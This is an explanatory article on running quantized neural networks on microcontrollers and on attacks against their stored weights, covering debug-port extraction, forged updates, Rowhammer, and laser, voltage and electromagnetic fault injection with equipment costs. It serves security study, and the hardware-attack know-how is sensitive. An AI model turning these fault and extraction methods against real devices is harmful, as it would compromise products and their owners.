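# Machine Learning on Microcontrollers: Memory Alteration and the Protection of Model Weights

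## How does a machine learning model run on a microcontroller?

A microcontroller is a single chip that holds a processor, memory and input/output circuits. It usually does one job inside a larger product, such as reading a sensor or driving a motor. TinyML is the practice of running trained machine learning models on such chips. The most familiar example is the small neural network that listens for a wake word like "OK Google". Other models predict when a factory machine will need maintenance, or use motion sensors to identify what a person is doing. David, Duke and colleagues (2020) reported more than 250 billion microcontrollers worldwide in *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, which describes Google's software for running these models. A typical microcontroller costs less than a few dollars and may draw only a few milliwatts.

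The model is stored in the product, so anyone who buys a smart doorbell also has the neural network inside it. The buyer may try to alter the data read from memory so that the model gives wrong outputs, or try to recover the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The difficulty of each attack depends on where the weights are stored and how the chip uses them.

### A very small computer

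Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, a survey led from Harvard, compared several microcontroller boards with larger devices, including a phone.

| Device | Working memory | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S24 (phone) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |

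The phone has roughly 13,000 times the working memory of the NUCLEO board and about 250,000 times the storage, but its clock is only about 27 times faster, so memory is a tighter limit than speed. David and colleagues also list an operating system, a file system, virtual memory and floating-point hardware among the features a TinyML program cannot count on.

### From training to 8-bit integers

A convenient example is the image classifier that Lai, Suda and Chandra (2018) used in *CMSIS-NN* to demonstrate a library of neural network routines for Arm's Cortex-M processors. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) later tried to steal the weights of a model with the same design in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*. The classifier sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures into the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images.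 Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture, and a fully connected layer turns the result into a score for each category.

Training happens on an ordinary computer, which handles each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Before the model goes onto the chip, a converter quantizes it by replacing each weight with a small integer, usually 8 bits long. Using 8-bit integers cuts the storage for weights to a quarter and avoids the need for floating-point arithmetic on the chip. Hector and colleagues call 8-bit quantization the de facto practice on microcontrollers.

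NNoM, an open-source deployment library that calls Arm's CMSIS-NN routines, scales by powers of two. For a group of weights W, such as those of one layer, the conversion is

d = ⌈log₂(max |W|)⌉

stored value = round(w × 2^(7 − d))

The first line finds the smallest power of two that covers the largest weight in the group, and the second scales the group to fit the 8-bit range. Suppose the largest weight in a layer has a magnitude of 0.4. Then log₂ 0.4 is about −1.32, which rounds up to d = −1, and the converter multiplies every weight by 2⁸ = 256. A weight of 0.3 becomes 76.8, stored as 77. Dividing 77 by 256 gives about 0.3008. Because the scale is a power of two, the chip can rescale its results by shifting bits instead of dividing.

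The stored integers are signed and use two's complement notation. The first bit is the most significant bit and, in a signed number, also the sign bit. It counts for −128 and the other seven bits count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 77 is 01001101. Inverting the last bit would give 76, changing the weight by 0.004. Inverting the first bit would give −51, changing the weight from 0.3 to −0.2.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the format formerly called TensorFlow Lite, allows any positive scale factor:

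real value = (stored value − zero point) × scale

Weights have a zero point of 0 and stored values from −127 to 127. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, may have a zero point anywhere from −128 to 127. A convolutional layer can have a separate scale for each filter, which improves accuracy. The converter can find the range of the weights directly, but the range of the activations depends on the inputs, so the developer has to run sample data through the model first. The microcontroller maker STMicroelectronics recommends a representative dataset for this in its guide *Quantized model support*.

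In Lai and colleagues' test, rounding lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% to 79.9%. But in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) found that small models can lose significant accuracy when the rounding comes only after training. They therefore simulated the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that tolerate it.

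### Into flash

The developer then builds the quantized model into the device's software. With Google's tools, the developer first saves the model as a FlatBuffer, a file format that a program can read in place without unpacking. Since most of these chips have no file system, the developer converts the file into a long array of numbers in C source code, compiles it with the rest of the program, and writes the result to the chip. STMicroelectronics' *How to deploy/manage the NPU memory initializers* shows a constant array of 159,593 64-bit words, about 1.3 MB of data, written in hexadecimal with nothing to mark where one weight ends and the next begins.

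*Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes two types of deployment tool. TensorFlow Lite Micro is a runtime, in which a general interpreter within the device's program steps through the model's list of operations and looks up the weights for each. NNoM and Edge Impulse instead translate the model into C or C++ code. David and colleagues preferred an interpreter partly because it keeps the model in one contiguous area that an update can replace, whereas generated code mixes weights and layer sizes into the executable. The interpreter added little processing time on a Cortex-M4 chip, taking less than 0.1% of the total for a person detector and 3 to 4% for a much smaller wake-word model.

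Both routes put the weights in flash, the memory that keeps its contents without power. A microcontroller usually has some flash on the same chip as the processor. The weights are stored there as ordinary integers unless the maker encrypts them.

SRAM is the fast working memory, and it loses its contents at power-off. During inference, when the model runs on an input, SRAM holds the input, the activations, and scratch space for intermediate results. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) makes the same division, counting weights and compiled code as flash use, and activations, scratch buffers and the program's stack as RAM use. A model too large for the SRAM can fail silently, so developers check the sizes in advance. TensorFlow Lite Micro uses a single fixed block of memory, called the arena, and plans at start-up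 which buffers can share space because the model never needs them at the same time.

The scratch space a model needs for its calculations can make it too large for a microcontroller. A common way to compute a convolution copies overlapping patches of the image into columns, so most pixels are stored many times. Lai and colleagues estimated that their classifier would need about 332 KB of memory with this method, which was more than their board had. Expanding only a few columns at a time reduced this to about 133 KB.

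Some products add external memory in separate chips on the circuit board. This memory holds far more than the microcontroller's internal memory but is slower to access.

### The inference loop

Almost all the work of a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. For one output of one layer, the processor does the following:

1. It sets a running total, the accumulator, to the bias, a learned constant that belongs to that output. If the network has no biases, it starts from zero.
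2. It reads a weight from flash and the matching input from SRAM, multiplies them, and adds the product to the accumulator.
3. It repeats this for every weight that feeds the output.
4. It scales the total back to 8 bits, cuts off anything outside the permitted range, and in most layers replaces negative results with zero.
5. It writes the result to SRAM, where it serves as an input to the next layer.

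Real code handles weights in small groups, but the logic stays the same. CMSIS-NN reads several 8-bit weights at once, widens them to 16 bits, and uses a processor instruction that performs two multiplications and adds both products. The weights are constants, but the chip must read them again for every inference, and a physical disturbance can alter a value on its way from flash to the processor.

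The shapes of the classifier's filters determine how much storage it needs. The first layer, for instance, has 32 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels across three colour channels, which makes 2,400 weights. The table lists the weight counts alongside the run times Lai and colleagues measured on a Cortex-M7 processor at 216 MHz.

| Layer | Weights | Storage at 8 bits | Positions at which each weight applies | Run time |
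|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2,400 | 2.3 KiB | 1,024 | 31.4 ms |
| Convolution 2 | 25,600 | 25 KiB | 256 | 42.8 ms |
| Convolution 3 | 51,200 | 50 KiB | 64 | 22.6 ms |
| Fully connected | 10,240 | 10 KiB | 1 | 0.1 ms |
| Total | 89,440 | 87.3 KiB | | 96.9 ms |

The model's weights would take 349 KiB if each were stored in 32 bits. Pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions and have no weights, add 2.2 ms, for a total of 99.1 ms per picture. The first layer holds less than 3% of the weights but takes about a third of the time, because each of its filters is applied at 1,024 positions in the picture. A wrong weight in one of these filters affects the result at all 1,024 positions.

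Hector and colleagues left biases out of their version, so the figure of 89,440 includes only weights. In networks that do have biases, Google's format stores them as 32-bit integers to match the accumulator, which sums the products of inputs and weights. The product of two 8-bit numbers can reach about 16,000, so three large products are enough to overflow a signed 16-bit total, which stops at 32,767. Each output of the second convolution sums 800 products, so the accumulator has 32 bits. A 32-bit bias can be added to it directly if the bias's scale equals the input scale times the weight scale. Jacob and colleagues add that biases need the extra precision because each one is used in many outputs, and an error in it shifts them all in the same direction, while rounding errors across hundreds of weights tend to cancel out.

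Storing biases in 32 bits takes very little extra memory. With one bias per filter or output, the classifier would have 138 biases, which would take up 552 bytes. NNoM uses even less by storing biases in 8 bits, so "an 8-bit model" can mean slightly different things in different tools.

### Two designs from 2026

In July 2026 a developer known as slvDev published a language model that runs on an ESP32-S3. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* describes the chip as built for sensor nodes and smart plugs. Killian (2026), in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*, put the chip's price below $10. The chip has 512 KB of SRAM, and the model has 28.9 million parameters, over 300 times as many as the image classifier.

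The esp32-ai model fits on a microcontroller because most of it stays in flash. According to its model card, 87% of the parameters form a lookup table, with 128 numbers for each of 32,768 vocabulary entries at each of six layers. To process one token (a word or piece of a word), the chip reads only the few rows for that token, which slvDev's *esp32-ai* puts at about 450 bytes. The other 13% of the parameters are also stored in flash, but at boot the program copies the ones it needs constantly into 8 MB of PSRAM, a larger and slower kind of RAM, so those weights are in both memories while the device runs. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model takes up 14.9 MB, and it produces 9.88 tokens per second.

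The total parameter count somewhat overstates the model's capability. Only 556,416 parameters, 2% of the total, belong to the core that does the computing. The model writes simple children's stories but cannot answer questions or follow instructions. It does show how much flash can increase the size of the model a cheap chip can store.

The other route is to add hardware. The STM32N6 family from STMicroelectronics has a neural accelerator, a separate circuit for the multiply-and-add work, alongside an ordinary Cortex-M processor. STMicroelectronics rates it at 600 billion operations per second, compared with 1 billion for neural networks on the older STM32H7. Memory is still as much of a concern despite the added speed. In *STMicroelectronics brings neural inference into microcontrollers*, a November review of the STM32N6x7, Peddie (2026) describes the engineering work as beginning with fitting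 the model into the available memory.

Unlike microcontrollers with the usual layout, these chips have no internal flash, according to STMicroelectronics' *How to deploy your AI model on STM32N6*. On the company's development board, the program and the weights are stored in a separate flash chip, while the activations use SRAM inside the microcontroller. Anyone who has the board may be able to copy the contents of the flash chip. For large models, activations can also be stored in external RAM. A memory report in STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* lists 20.1 kB of weights in external flash and 4.0 kB of activations in one internal memory bank for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The *Hardware* page of BirdNET, a project that recognises birds by their sound, assigns its weights to the same external flash chip.

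The accelerator can read weights directly from flash, but a developer may instead have a small model copied into SRAM before inference to increase speed or save power. Encryption of the weights is also available, but the developer has to turn it on.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means the weights, and anything they might reveal about the training data, stay secret. Integrity means the stored model and its answers remain as the developer intended. Availability means the model works when the device needs it. If someone copies the model in a doorbell, the doorbell may keep working perfectly, and its owner would never notice the loss of confidentiality. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning in much the same way, although the OECD's summary of its list has "privacy" in place of confidentiality.

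In practice, these categories overlap. Huckelberry and colleagues scored each kind of attack by its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They gave fault injection, which physically disturbs a chip so that it computes or reads something wrong, a high impact on integrity and availability and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality score is too low, because Hector and colleagues had already used simulated and real faults to recover secret weights.

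Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including the weights, and a black-box attacker as having only limited access, typically the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. In Hector and colleagues' grey-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture but none of its weights, and has less than 10% of the training data. This is a fair assumption for many products, since the architecture is sometimes public or easy to guess.

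These labels don't describe what the attacker can do to the hardware. Hector and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who can query the device without limit, inject faults into it, and practise on a second copy of the chip.

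## Why are microcontrollers exposed to memory alteration?

An attacker can usually buy a second copy of the device. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, tested a Cortex-M3 chip under that assumption. As a deliberate worst case, their evaluator knows the model completely, can query it without limit, and has full access to the device or to clones of it. Huckelberry and colleagues use a broader threat model (a description of what the attacker can do). Their attacker can reach the device physically or over its network, send it any data packet, and has the tools for complex physical attacks.

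Owners have access to their devices but may have little reason to alter the memory. Corrupting the wake-word model in their own speaker, for example, only makes the speaker work less well. They have more reason to interfere when the device monitors them, as an electricity meter does, or when they want the model's weights. Strangers can also reach some devices, such as a sensor on an outside wall or in a field.

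### Three kinds of alteration

An attacker can change the stored weights, change a weight only as the processor reads it, or disturb the program that uses the weights.

| Kind | What changes | How long it lasts | Would a later check of the flash find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent rewriting | The weights in memory | Until someone restores them | Yes |
| Transient change on reading | The value that reaches the processor | One read | No |
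| Change to the running program | An instruction, for example one that the processor skips | Usually one run, though an error can linger in SRAM | No |

Dumont and colleagues produced transient changes by aiming a laser at the flash while the processor was reading a weight. The laser forced one bit of the value to 1 but did not change the stored bit, so the next undisturbed read returned the correct weight.

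*The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) cites an experiment by Gaine and colleagues that disrupted the running program of an 8-bit image classifier on a Cortex-M4 chip. Skipping a single instruction was enough to change a prediction or leave an error that affected later computations, even though every weight remained correct.

Some devices copy their weights into RAM at start-up. Changing that copy also counts as rewriting, but a restart undoes the change because the program reloads the intact weights from flash.

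### Testing the usual explanations

Practising on a spare device helps an attacker most if a fault behaves the same way each time. Breier and colleagues repeatedly disturbed a memory chip with electromagnetic pulses, and errors appeared at the same pattern of addresses across power cycles and several days of testing. Dumont and colleagues also found their laser faults perfectly reproducible. Neither result shows how well a fault carries over from one unit to another, but it probably does so fairly well, with some recalibration, since chips of the same model share a physical layout. Attackers can also buy spare phones and laptops, so this advantage isn't specific to microcontrollers.

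Fixed memory addresses set microcontrollers apart from computers and phones, which have a memory management unit. This circuit gives each program its own map of memory and lets the operating system move data around. Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a study of Arm's Cortex-M processors, that these chips have no such unit. All the software shares one set of physical addresses, and the weights normally sit at the same address in every device with the same software.

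On a typical microcontroller, an attacker needs to find the weights only once. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder attack, on a Linux server. Over 40 loads of one network, the memory pages the researchers wanted to corrupt took 79 different positions in the order in which Linux allocates memory. The researchers had to profile how the program loaded to get around this.

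Missing isolation is the best-documented weakness. Tan and colleagues examined 1,797 software images from real Cortex-M products:

- Only 10 ran any of their code with reduced privileges.
- 1,773 did not use a memory protection unit, a circuit that can forbid a piece of code to read or write a given region.
- Of the 1,458 images for chips from Nordic, a maker of wireless microcontrollers, 32 turned on the protection against reading memory through the debug port.

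When all code has full privileges, a bug in the Bluetooth software can also affect the neural network. Nordic chips account for 81% of the sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for industrial controllers or cars, and the images predate 2024. Still, the figures suggest that much of the exposure comes from makers leaving existing protections turned off. Huckelberry and colleagues likewise describe secure boot, which checks the software's signature before it starts, as readily available on ordinary microcontrollers.

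Encrypting model weights depends more on the hardware. TrustZone, Arm's system for separating trusted code from the rest, does not encrypt memory, and the smallest Cortex-M designs lack TrustZone. A developer who wants encrypted weights therefore needs a separate mechanism.

A microcontroller running a model has little spare capacity, but how much this limits security depends on the protection. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a keyword-spotting model that uses 216 KB of a chip's 320 KB of SRAM and 687 KB of its 1 MB of flash, leaving about 100 KB of SRAM and 300 KB of flash. A library for TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, can take 45 to 300 KB, not counting the networking code it needs. Running every calculation twice to catch faults would also roughly double the computing time. However, some encryption routines fit in less than 1 KB of code, so limited memory is a much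 weaker explanation for having no protection at all than for lacking heavy protections.

### Ways to rewrite the weights

A laser isn't necessary for persistent rewriting if the device has a way to accept new data and doesn't check who is sending it.

Developers use a debug port to load a program and inspect the chip's memory. If the maker leaves the port open in the finished product, an attacker can use it to read the model, alter particular weights and write the result back. Huckelberry and colleagues cite research in which investigators extracted memory from commercial products by Amazon, Google, LG, Samsung and Asus, through debug ports or directly from storage.

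In unauthorised reflashing, an attacker replaces the software image over the debug port or sometimes a USB connection. An attacker who can also read the original image can change the model and leave the rest of the device working normally. Without the original, the attacker may have to replace everything, which the owner is more likely to notice. If the device has a separate flash chip, an attacker can also rewrite or swap that chip without going through the processor.

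Many devices receive software updates by radio, and an attacker can forge an update if the device doesn't check for a signature. The survey describes an update system called Minerva that relies on a checksum, a short number computed from the file to reveal transmission errors. A checksum contains no secret, so anyone who knows the format can forge an update and compute a matching checksum. Most TinyML devices hold the program and model in one image, so a forged update can replace both. A newer system, RIOT-ML, can update a single layer of the model. It also checks signatures, which stops this attack if the signing key stays secret.

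**A software flaw** can let an attacker alter memory. For example, if a program doesn't check the length of an incoming message, the excess data can overwrite adjacent memory, including activations or weights in RAM. Changing flash usually takes another step, because the processor has to instruct the flash controller to erase and write. An attacker who controls a fully privileged program can do that too, unless write protection prevents it. Tan and colleagues list an arithmetic error in Microchip's development kit that gave access to flash memory, and an overflow in FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for microcontrollers, that let an attacker run privileged code.

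It is less clear how often attackers could exploit such flaws remotely. Huckelberry and colleagues see very little opportunity for remote attacks on TinyML devices, except through communication and update software, since a sensor that only reports its results has no reason to offer services to users. That exception is large, because well over half of the flaws that Tan and colleagues classified were failures to check data in communication code such as Bluetooth and TCP/IP. A wireless sensor has to run some of that code even if it offers no services to users.

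### Rowhammer and the limits of software attacks

Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in DRAM, the main memory of computers, phones and graphics cards, using software alone. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, and the cells sit in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows next to it. A program that opens a row often enough can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit changes.

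The capacitors leak even without an attack, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. The attacker has to open a row enough times between two refreshes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number required fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the later DDR4, and to 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Memory makers have added circuits meant to detect rows that are opened unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers can get around these circuits by using decoy rows.

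To attack a model this way, someone normally has to run a program on the same machine and get the model's data placed in memory cells that flip. Customers who share a graphics card in the cloud may be able to do both. *GPUHammer* reports eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000 card. One flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56 to 80%, partly because the models stored their weights as floating-point numbers, where flipping one bit can change a value enormously.

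NVIDIA mainly recommended turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card with error correction off. On an A6000 with error correction on, some bits flipped in groups of two or three, and the team still gave an ordinary program full control of the system.

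Cheaper hardware with DRAM is vulnerable too. Plin, Fauberteau and Nguyen (2025), in *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)*, used the graphics processor of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. Five runs of more than 20 hours each produced an average of 1,024 bit flips. The flips were in their own test data, so the experiment demonstrates the fault but not an attack on a model. *Nethammer* (2018) proposed causing flips through network requests, without running an attacker's program on the machine. Its test on an Arm device hammered the memory from the device itself rather than over the network, and produced four flips in ten hours.

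Rowhammer exploits the leaking capacitors in DRAM, so it doesn't affect weights stored in a microcontroller's internal flash. Flash traps charge in an insulated part of a transistor, where it can stay for years without a refresh. SRAM uses a small circuit that holds its own state, so it doesn't have these capacitors either. Dumont and colleagues therefore treat Rowhammer as a DRAM attack that doesn't apply to microcontrollers.

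Rowhammer would also be of little use on most of these chips. Attackers use it to make one program change memory that belongs to another. Where all code runs with full privileges, a hostile program can write to that memory directly.

Microcontrollers with external RAM are a possible exception. The ESP32-S3 language model keeps some weights in PSRAM, which consists of DRAM cells with built-in refresh. Rowhammer targets DRAM cells, but the experiments above all used the faster memory of computers and graphics cards, so they don't show that an attack on PSRAM would work.

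### Are microcontrollers especially exposed?

A microcontroller is much easier to alter by hand than a server in a locked building, though the difference shrinks if the attacker runs the server. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported an attack that combines control of a server with a device inserted in the path to its DDR5 memory. The attack feeds old encrypted data back to the processor, defeating protections that Intel and AMD designed to keep a customer's data safe even from the server's operator.

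Phones are a closer comparison, since their owners also hold the hardware. A phone normally isolates its programs from each other and checks its software at startup, so making lasting changes to its memory should be harder than on a typical microcontroller. But phones have DRAM and run software from many sources, which gives a remote attacker more ways to attack them.

Practising on a spare chip also helps an attacker less with DRAM, because the cells that flip differ from chip to chip. Fei (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that earlier Rowhammer attacks on neural networks varied significantly in strength between devices for this reason. Fei's own attack worked consistently on three DDR4 chips, but it first has to map the flippable bits of each target.

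Microcontrollers are therefore more exposed than servers and larger edge devices to attackers with physical access, particularly when the maker has left the protections off. They aren't more exposed to memory alteration in general, because attackers can use Rowhammer to alter memory remotely on servers and larger edge devices, but not on most microcontrollers.

### What the severity scores leave out

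Huckelberry and colleagues rated each attack with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard with a maximum of 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium and those from 7.0 as high. "Adjacent network" means the attacker is on the same local network as the device.

| Attack | Access | Complexity | High impact on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged model update | Adjacent network | High | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | 7.5 |
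| Eavesdropping | Adjacent network | Low | Confidentiality | 6.5 |
| Reflashing | Physical | Low | Integrity, availability | 6.1 |
| Fault injection | Physical | High | Integrity, availability | 5.7 |
| Memory extraction | Physical | Low | Confidentiality | 4.6 |

Eavesdropping and memory extraction have the same ratings except for access, which alone accounts for the gap between 6.5 and 4.6. For attacks like these, which need no login and no action by the user, the CVSS formula is

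score = impact + 8.22 × access × complexity × 0.85 × 0.85

with the result rounded up to one decimal. The access factor is 0.2 for physical contact, 0.62 for an adjacent network and 0.85 for the wider internet. Reflashing has an impact of 5.18 and a low complexity, which counts as 0.77, so the second term adds only 0.91 and the score is 6.1. If an attacker could do the same damage from an adjacent network, the second term would be 2.84 and the score 8.1.

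This is reasonable as a measure of how many people could attack a given device, since far more people can send data to a doorbell than can open it unnoticed. But the formula doesn't account for how many devices one successful attack affects. Rewriting the weights in one doorbell damages only that doorbell, while reading them out gives the attacker the model in every doorbell that runs the same version. The attacker can do this at home on a unit they bought.

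An attacker who has extracted the weights can look for an object or pattern that the model misclassifies. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) argues that such an object or pattern keeps working whenever a deployed model encounters it, which could affect millions of devices. Memory extraction has the lowest score in the table, but for a widely sold product it could easily be more serious than reflashing.

If the survey had also rated the loss of confidentiality from fault injection as high, that attack would score 6.4 instead of 5.7.

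### Accidental errors

Memory can also change without an attacker. Radiation can flip a bit, flash cells wear out after being erased many times, and a chip that runs at a very low voltage to save energy may misread a cell. A worn cell can cause a persistent error in a weight, while a dip in voltage may affect only one read or make the processor execute an instruction incorrectly.

Accidental errors can flip any bit in memory. The CIFAR-10 classifier's 89,440 weights contain 715,520 bits, so a random flip among them has a one-in-eight chance of hitting a weight's sign bit and a 1-in-715,520 chance of hitting the most damaging bit. An attacker who knows the model can target that bit directly, so a manufacturer can learn little about deliberate attacks from radiation tests. Breier and colleagues cite one such test in which a network with 1-bit weights made 39% fewer output errors than a 32-bit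 version, but a somewhat larger share of its errors changed the final classification.

Abumandour and colleagues compared random and targeted bit flips in ten quantized models. In most of them, up to 64 random flips left the median accuracy almost unchanged. They then restricted the flips to the few numbers that a quantized model keeps at high precision, such as 32-bit biases. Within 32 flips, each of the six smaller networks fell to the level of guessing in at least 89.8% of runs, assuming that every intended flip succeeded. The attacker needed to know only where the model stored these numbers, not their values.

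One of the six was DS-CNN, a speech-command model with about 22,600 parameters, small enough for a microcontroller. Its biases take up 9.7% of its parameter bits, a larger share than in the other five, so random bit flips hit them more often. Up to 64 random flips reduced DS-CNN's accuracy to chance level in 33.4% of runs.

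## How does a physical disturbance change what the chip reads?

A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, storage elements called flip-flops capture the values at their inputs, and the logic between them starts on the next calculation. This only works if the logic finishes in time:

clock period > delay through the logic + setup time

The setup time is the short interval before a clock tick during which a value must stay constant. If an attacker prevents the value from settling before this interval begins, even for one tick, a flip-flop can capture an old or half-finished value, and the chip continues computing with it.

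*A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this timing limit to explain most fault injection. A clock glitch inserts a tick too early, which shortens the left side of the inequality. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply, which slows the logic and lengthens the right side. The paper cites experiments in which both glitches caused the same faults. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip changes voltages beneath the coil. This can break the timing limit, disturb the flip-flops while they capture a value, or possibly do both. A laser acts more directly, because light frees electric charge in silicon and the resulting current can change a value.

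| Method | What it disturbs | Precision | Does the attacker have to open the chip? | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Timing of the whole chip | Can pick a moment, but not a place | No | $50 to $600 |
| Voltage glitch | Power supply of the whole chip | Can pick a moment, but not a place | No | $50 to $600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Voltages in one area | Local, but rarely a single chosen bit | No, if the package is ordinary plastic | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
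| Laser | A small group of transistors | Down to a single bit | Yes | $500 to over $50,000 |

The costs are Liu and colleagues' estimates, mostly from retail prices. Each method also has its own requirements. Breier and Hou (2022) point out in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* that a clock glitch doesn't work on a chip that generates its clock internally, and that a voltage glitch requires access to the power line. To use a laser, the attacker usually has to remove the packaging from the back of the chip and sometimes thin the silicon, which can damage the circuit or its wiring.

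### How light turns a 0 into a 1

Lasers have produced the best-understood fault in flash memory. Each bit in flash depends on whether a transistor holds trapped charge. In the usual arrangement, trapped charge blocks the current and represents a 0, while a transistor without it conducts and represents a 1. A bit-set fault then happens as follows:

1. The processor asks for a value, and the flash memory selects the transistors that hold it.
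2. A sensing circuit compares the current through each of these transistors with a reference. Current above the reference counts as a 1.
3. Laser light reaches one of the transistors during the read and induces an extra current.
4. If the transistor holds a 0, the extra current lifts the total above the reference, and the sensing circuit outputs a 1. If it already holds a 1, the output stays the same.
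5. The processor receives the altered value, but the trapped charge stays where it was. The next undisturbed read returns the correct value.

In symbols, the circuit reads a 1 when

I(cell) + I(light) > I(reference)

The light only adds current, so it can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0.

The experiments fit this account. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, tested a Cortex-M3 chip with two 32-bit values, one all zeros to reveal any bit the laser forced to 1, and one all ones to reveal any bit it forced to 0. They could set each of the 32 bits individually but never cleared any. With two laser beams, they set two bits in the same read. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* (2020) reports the same kind of single-bit fault in flash from two manufacturers.

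In that second study, only one bit changed even though the beam was far wider than a storage transistor. This is probably because the memory spreads the bits of each value across the array, so the beam lights many transistors but only one that belongs to the value the processor is reading. Dumont and colleagues' 2021 results support this explanation, since moving the beam in one direction changed which bit they hit, while moving it in the other direction did not.

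### What a bit-set fault can do to a weight

The effect of the fault depends on the stored data. The weight of 0.3 in the earlier example is stored as 01001101. Setting the sign bit changes the weight to −0.2. Setting the bit worth 32 instead changes it to 0.43, and setting the last bit has no effect because it is already 1.

A bit-set fault can make a positive weight negative, but not the reverse. A stored −1 consists entirely of ones, so no bit-set fault can change it. This limits an attacker who wants to do damage but helps one who wants to learn the weights. If a fault on a particular bit changes the model's output, that bit must have been 0, and the safe-error attack builds on this.

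The fault also lasts for only one read. The processor usually fetches a convolutional weight many times for each picture, and one pulse corrupts only one of those fetches, so it should do less harm than a lasting change to the same bit. But if the fault occurs while a device is copying its weights into RAM at start-up, the wrong value stays there until the next restart.

A laser attack can still leave traces. In *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers*, Dutertre, Pommies and Bertrand permanently changed stored data by using laser light during reads. An opened package is also evidence if anyone inspects the device.

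### Skipped and corrupted instructions

Flash holds the program as well as the weights, and the processor must read each instruction before carrying it out. *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (2019) describes laser faults that occur during this read. One altered bit can turn an instruction into a different one, perhaps one that has no effect, as if the processor had skipped the original. An electromagnetic pulse can have the same result by disturbing the timing of the signals.

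The instructions that control loops are obvious targets in a neural network, because a single one determines whether thousands of calculations run. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) tested this on a Cortex-M4 chip in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*. The chip ran an 8-bit model with 70,914 parameters that sorts small greyscale pictures of clothing into ten categories.

The model's first convolutional layer has 32 filters, which the NNoM code computes one after another in a loop. After each filter, a branch instruction sends the processor back to the start of the loop if any filters remain. When the team used one electromagnetic pulse to skip that branch, the processor went on to the next step without computing the remaining filters. The team repeated the attack at different points in the loop, and the results nearly matched those of a simulation. The differences came from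 pulses that had no effect or crashed the board.

If the loop ended at one of the first filters, the model tended to repeat its answer for the previous picture. The program stores the layer's results in SRAM, and the shortened loop had not overwritten the old ones. Gaine and colleagues give the example of a device that identifies people. An attacker could wait until an authorised person has used the device, then cause a fault while trying to use it themselves. The next normal inference overwrites the old results, leaving no evidence in memory.

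The team also disturbed the instruction that stores a bias. The laser made the chip store a memory address, a much larger number, in place of the bias. Electromagnetic pulses produced different wrong biases. In a third test, the team targeted the code that replaces negative results with zero. The laser made the chip skip the replacement, as the simulation predicted, but the electromagnetic pulses sometimes also set positive results to zero. Gaine and colleagues attributed the difference to the laser's better spatial accuracy.

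Clock glitches can end loops early as well. A 2026 paper by Hommes and colleagues describes a 2022 experiment on an 8-bit chip, in which Fukuda and colleagues interrupted the loop that turns a model's final scores into probabilities. Only the first category had received a value by then, so the model chose it for every input.

### A closer look at single instructions

Most of this work treats a fault as a skipped instruction without checking what happened to the data. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) also examined the data in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. They tested Cortex-M4 chips as they copied data and multiplied inputs by weights, the two operations that take up most of the time in a small neural network.

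To copy a pixel, the processor loads it from memory into a register, a tiny store inside the processor, and then writes it to its new location. In one case the register held 54 from the previous pixel and should have received 73. If the pulse had made the processor skip the load, the register would still have held 54. It held 0, so the processor must have carried out the load but received corrupted data.

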